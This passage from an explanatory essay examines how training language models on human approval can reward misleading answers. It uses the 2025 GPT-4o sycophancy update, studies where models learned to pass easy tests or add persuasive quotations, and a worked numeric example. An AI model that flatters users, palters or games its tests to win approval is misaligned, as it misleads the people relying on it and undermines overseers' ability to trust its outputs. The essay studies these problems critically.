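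So the reading results are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. They are better evidence of what happens when nobody who scores an answer can check it, as with the rater who knew nothing about South Africa and preferred the fuller reply. There is less reason to doubt the programming result. The code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases, which matters, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training or any of the human judging, and they examined only one of the three runs in full.

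*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared a model before and after RLHF, also supports the original claim. After RLHF, the share of replies that received the top satisfaction rating rose by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. In a test set about products for sale, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. These categories measure misleading language rather than accuracy, but a rater who checked each sentence separately would miss paltering.

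Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, through feedback from users rather than hired raters. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT, which, by OpenAI's count, 500 million people used each week. On 24 April the company began releasing an update that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

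OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), described the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written guidelines and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked good separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

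Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' vague unease because the trial users had responded well.

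The user trial could not have been much of a check. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and how much people used the product. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up, so the model was likely to do well in the trial whether or not it had become more useful.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised that problems such as deception, made-up facts or an unsuitable personality could stop a release even if users liked the model. It also promised to make tests for sycophancy part of its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even small updates. In the earlier post, the company had also promised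 to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI is the only source for most of this, and neither post gives figures for the test results or for how sycophantic the model became. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. Sycophancy may also have causes outside this kind of training. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) argues that better alignment alone won't cure it among several models working together. Still, the second post strongly suggests that OpenAI rewarded approval in training, tested for it, and got a model that won approval.

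A thumbs-up is good evidence that a user liked a reply when she read it, but if she had asked whether to stop taking her tablets, it is hardly evidence that the advice was sound. Like the doctor's drug in Plato's dialogue, a flattering reply can seem better without being truer, and she may regret the advice next week. Measuring long-term satisfaction would catch some of those regrets, but only where she finds out that the advice was wrong.

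### How approval and truth come apart

Ratings can track truth quite well on the answers a team first collects but stop tracking it after training, even if the raters judge exactly as before.

Suppose a model answers 100 difficult questions and gets half of them right. It adds an impressive quotation to four of its answers, two right and two wrong. Raters, who can't check everything, approve 70 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones without a quotation, but 90 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones with a quotation.

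At this stage raters approve about 51 of the answers, and about 35 of those are right. Approval is therefore useful evidence of correctness, since 69 percent of approved answers are right, compared with half of all answers. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers with the features that distinguish approved answers from the rest, which include quotations as well as some signs of correctness.

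The language model now produces many variations, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Adding a quotation raises approval of a right answer by 20 points and of a wrong answer by 50, so quotations help the model's score most when its answer is wrong. Getting more answers right would also raise its score, but the model may not be able to do that, whereas it can add a quotation to any answer. Suppose it ends up adding one every time.

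| | Before training | After, if it can't find more right answers | After, if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Approved answers | 51 | 85 | 89 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 69% | 53% | 91% |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 32% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle column, approval has risen by 34 points and accuracy hasn't changed. The correlation between approval and correctness has fallen from 0.39 to 0.14. In the last column, the model is much better, but approval is 89 instead of 85, so a team that looks only at approval can hardly tell the two cases apart.

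The middle column resembles the results Wen and colleagues reported, and the last column resembles those Chandna and colleagues got when they restored the stories. Whether training on approval improves accuracy seems to depend a good deal on whether the model is able to answer correctly.

Training on approval can also make a model less accurate. Sometimes the right reply is that the passage doesn't contain the answer, and no quotation can support that. If raters approve this reply 70 percent of the time and a wrong answer with a quotation 80 percent of the time, training rewards the wrong answer more.

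As thumbs ratings gain weight in the reward, the highest-scoring reply can switch suddenly from a candid one to a flattering one. Suppose a company's main signal gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while its thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 35 percent of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.755 to 0.705. At 45 percent, the flattering one does, 0.735 to 0.685. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves more generally that when two ways of answering earn equal reward, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the best policy from one to the other. A penalty for straying from the original model makes the switch more gradual. The proof assumes ideal training that always finds the best policy, which real training doesn't, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it weighted the signals. Still, the result may help explain why an update that OpenAI expected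 to be fairly subtle had such a visible effect.

The reward model can mispredict what raters would approve, and, separately, the raters can be wrong about what is true. New ratings of the trained model's answers would help to correct the reward model, but raters would still approve 80 percent of the wrong answers that included a quotation. Asking each rater the same question twice can reveal verdicts that don't reflect a settled opinion, but it wouldn't solve this problem either, since a rater can fall for the same quotation both times.

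Reward models can also make odd errors of their own. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", more than 100,000 replies for each model. Of two models from the same developer, one scored "LOVE" highest and the other "freedom". Both ranked some words for minority groups among the worst replies, probably because those words had often appeared in the harmful text that raters rejected. The models also overvalued common tokens. Reward models normally score long answers, so a test with one-word replies may exaggerate the problem, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) also describes biases that persist in reward models.

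### Programs that test the answer

Some companies don't use raters for questions that a program can check. The program compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs code on test cases, and the outcome becomes the reward. Confidence, flattery and invented quotations don't increase that reward.

A program checks only what someone has told it to check. The reward in Wen and colleagues' programming task came from a program that ran two easy tests, and the trained model learned to write code that passed easy tests. Correctness improved when the reward used the full set of tests. Even 34 tests can miss an error, and people chose those tests too, but they chose them without a time limit and before there was any answer that could persuade them.

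Checking only the final answer also leaves the quality of the explanation untested. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer to the reading questions, it chose correctly more often, but its arguments were generally unconvincing and many raters said they weren't sure. *The Policy Cliff* similarly points out that if the only reward is for being correct, a rambling solution earns as much as a concise one. A company that wants clear explanations therefore has to add another signal, which will often be somebody's opinion.

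For many questions, no program is available to check the answer. A program can check a dose against the official table, but it can't easily check whether a long reply to a worried patient gives her a false impression. It also can't determine whether she liked the tone, so the team needs her own judgment on that.

Another possible check is a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried one that had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own trained model, it did little better than guessing.

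### Scoring reward models on preference and on correctness

A team can also test the reward model before using it. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, describes Preference Proxy Evaluations, which scores a reward model separately on picking the reply that people preferred and on picking the correct one. The first score uses 16,038 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, with a record of which reply a person preferred. The second uses 2,555 prompts whose answers can be verified, with 32 different answers to each.

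The reward model in the example would do well on the first part, because people like the quotations. It would do worse on the second whenever it had to compare a right answer without a quotation to a wrong answer with one. A single test of human preference would not have revealed this weakness.

Having 32 answers to each prompt is useful because choosing the highest-scoring one has an effect similar to a small amount of training. Suppose one answer in fifty contains a flaw that the reward model wrongly scores very highly. The chance that at least one answer has the flaw is about 8 percent in a set of four and about 48 percent in a set of 32, and whenever one does, the reward model will choose a flawed answer. If its choices become less accurate as the sets get larger, it will probably be a bad guide in training, which searches through far more than 32 answers.

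Frick and colleagues also compared the scores with the quality of language models after RLHF, which is a sensible check on the benchmark. But like rewards from programs, the correctness scores cover only questions with verifiable answers. A reward model that recognises correct algebra may still give a high score to an invented quotation about history.

### Raters with more time, information or help

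One reply is that approval failed because the raters were hurried and badly informed, and that under better conditions approval would again be a guide to truth. Using the answer key for the reading questions already depends on a similar assumption, since the key consists of verdicts from other readers who had as much time as they liked.

The results of Chandna and colleagues support the reply to some extent. A model trained with a reward model that had the story reached 72 percent accuracy, while one trained with a reward model that lacked it made no progress. But the judge and the model answering the questions either both had the story or both lacked it. A model that can't see the story would struggle under any judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better judging. It also used no human raters. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time or more expert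 raters would have made a difference.

The GPT-4o case is also suggestive. The expert testers, who knew the company's guidelines and spent a long time with the model, were uneasy about a version that ordinary users liked. But they didn't identify what was wrong, and their unease stands out partly because we now know that OpenAI withdrew the update.

Other models can also help raters by pointing out errors in an answer, writing more test cases, or arguing the opposite side in a debate. The hope is that false claims will be easier to expose than to defend. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when a language model supplies the ratings, debate makes models less likely to raise their score without doing the task properly. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether human raters would benefit as much. Wen and colleagues complained in 2024 that most research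 on assistance had not tested it on errors that were misleading in this way, which are the errors raters need help with.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), which is about models that work through tasks in several steps, warns that more rounds of human correction could make a model more sycophantic if each round pushes it towards agreement. This would happen if the person correcting the model rewarded it for giving in. She could avoid this by rewarding it for standing by correct answers, but only if she knows which answers are correct.

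*RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating what would happen if the user followed the advice, and only then asking her to rate it. This puts into practice the argument about tomorrow's fever, because the rater no longer has to predict the outcome herself. However, a model has to write the simulated outcome, and if it wrongly predicts that the patient will recover, the rater will approve the wrong dose more confidently than before.
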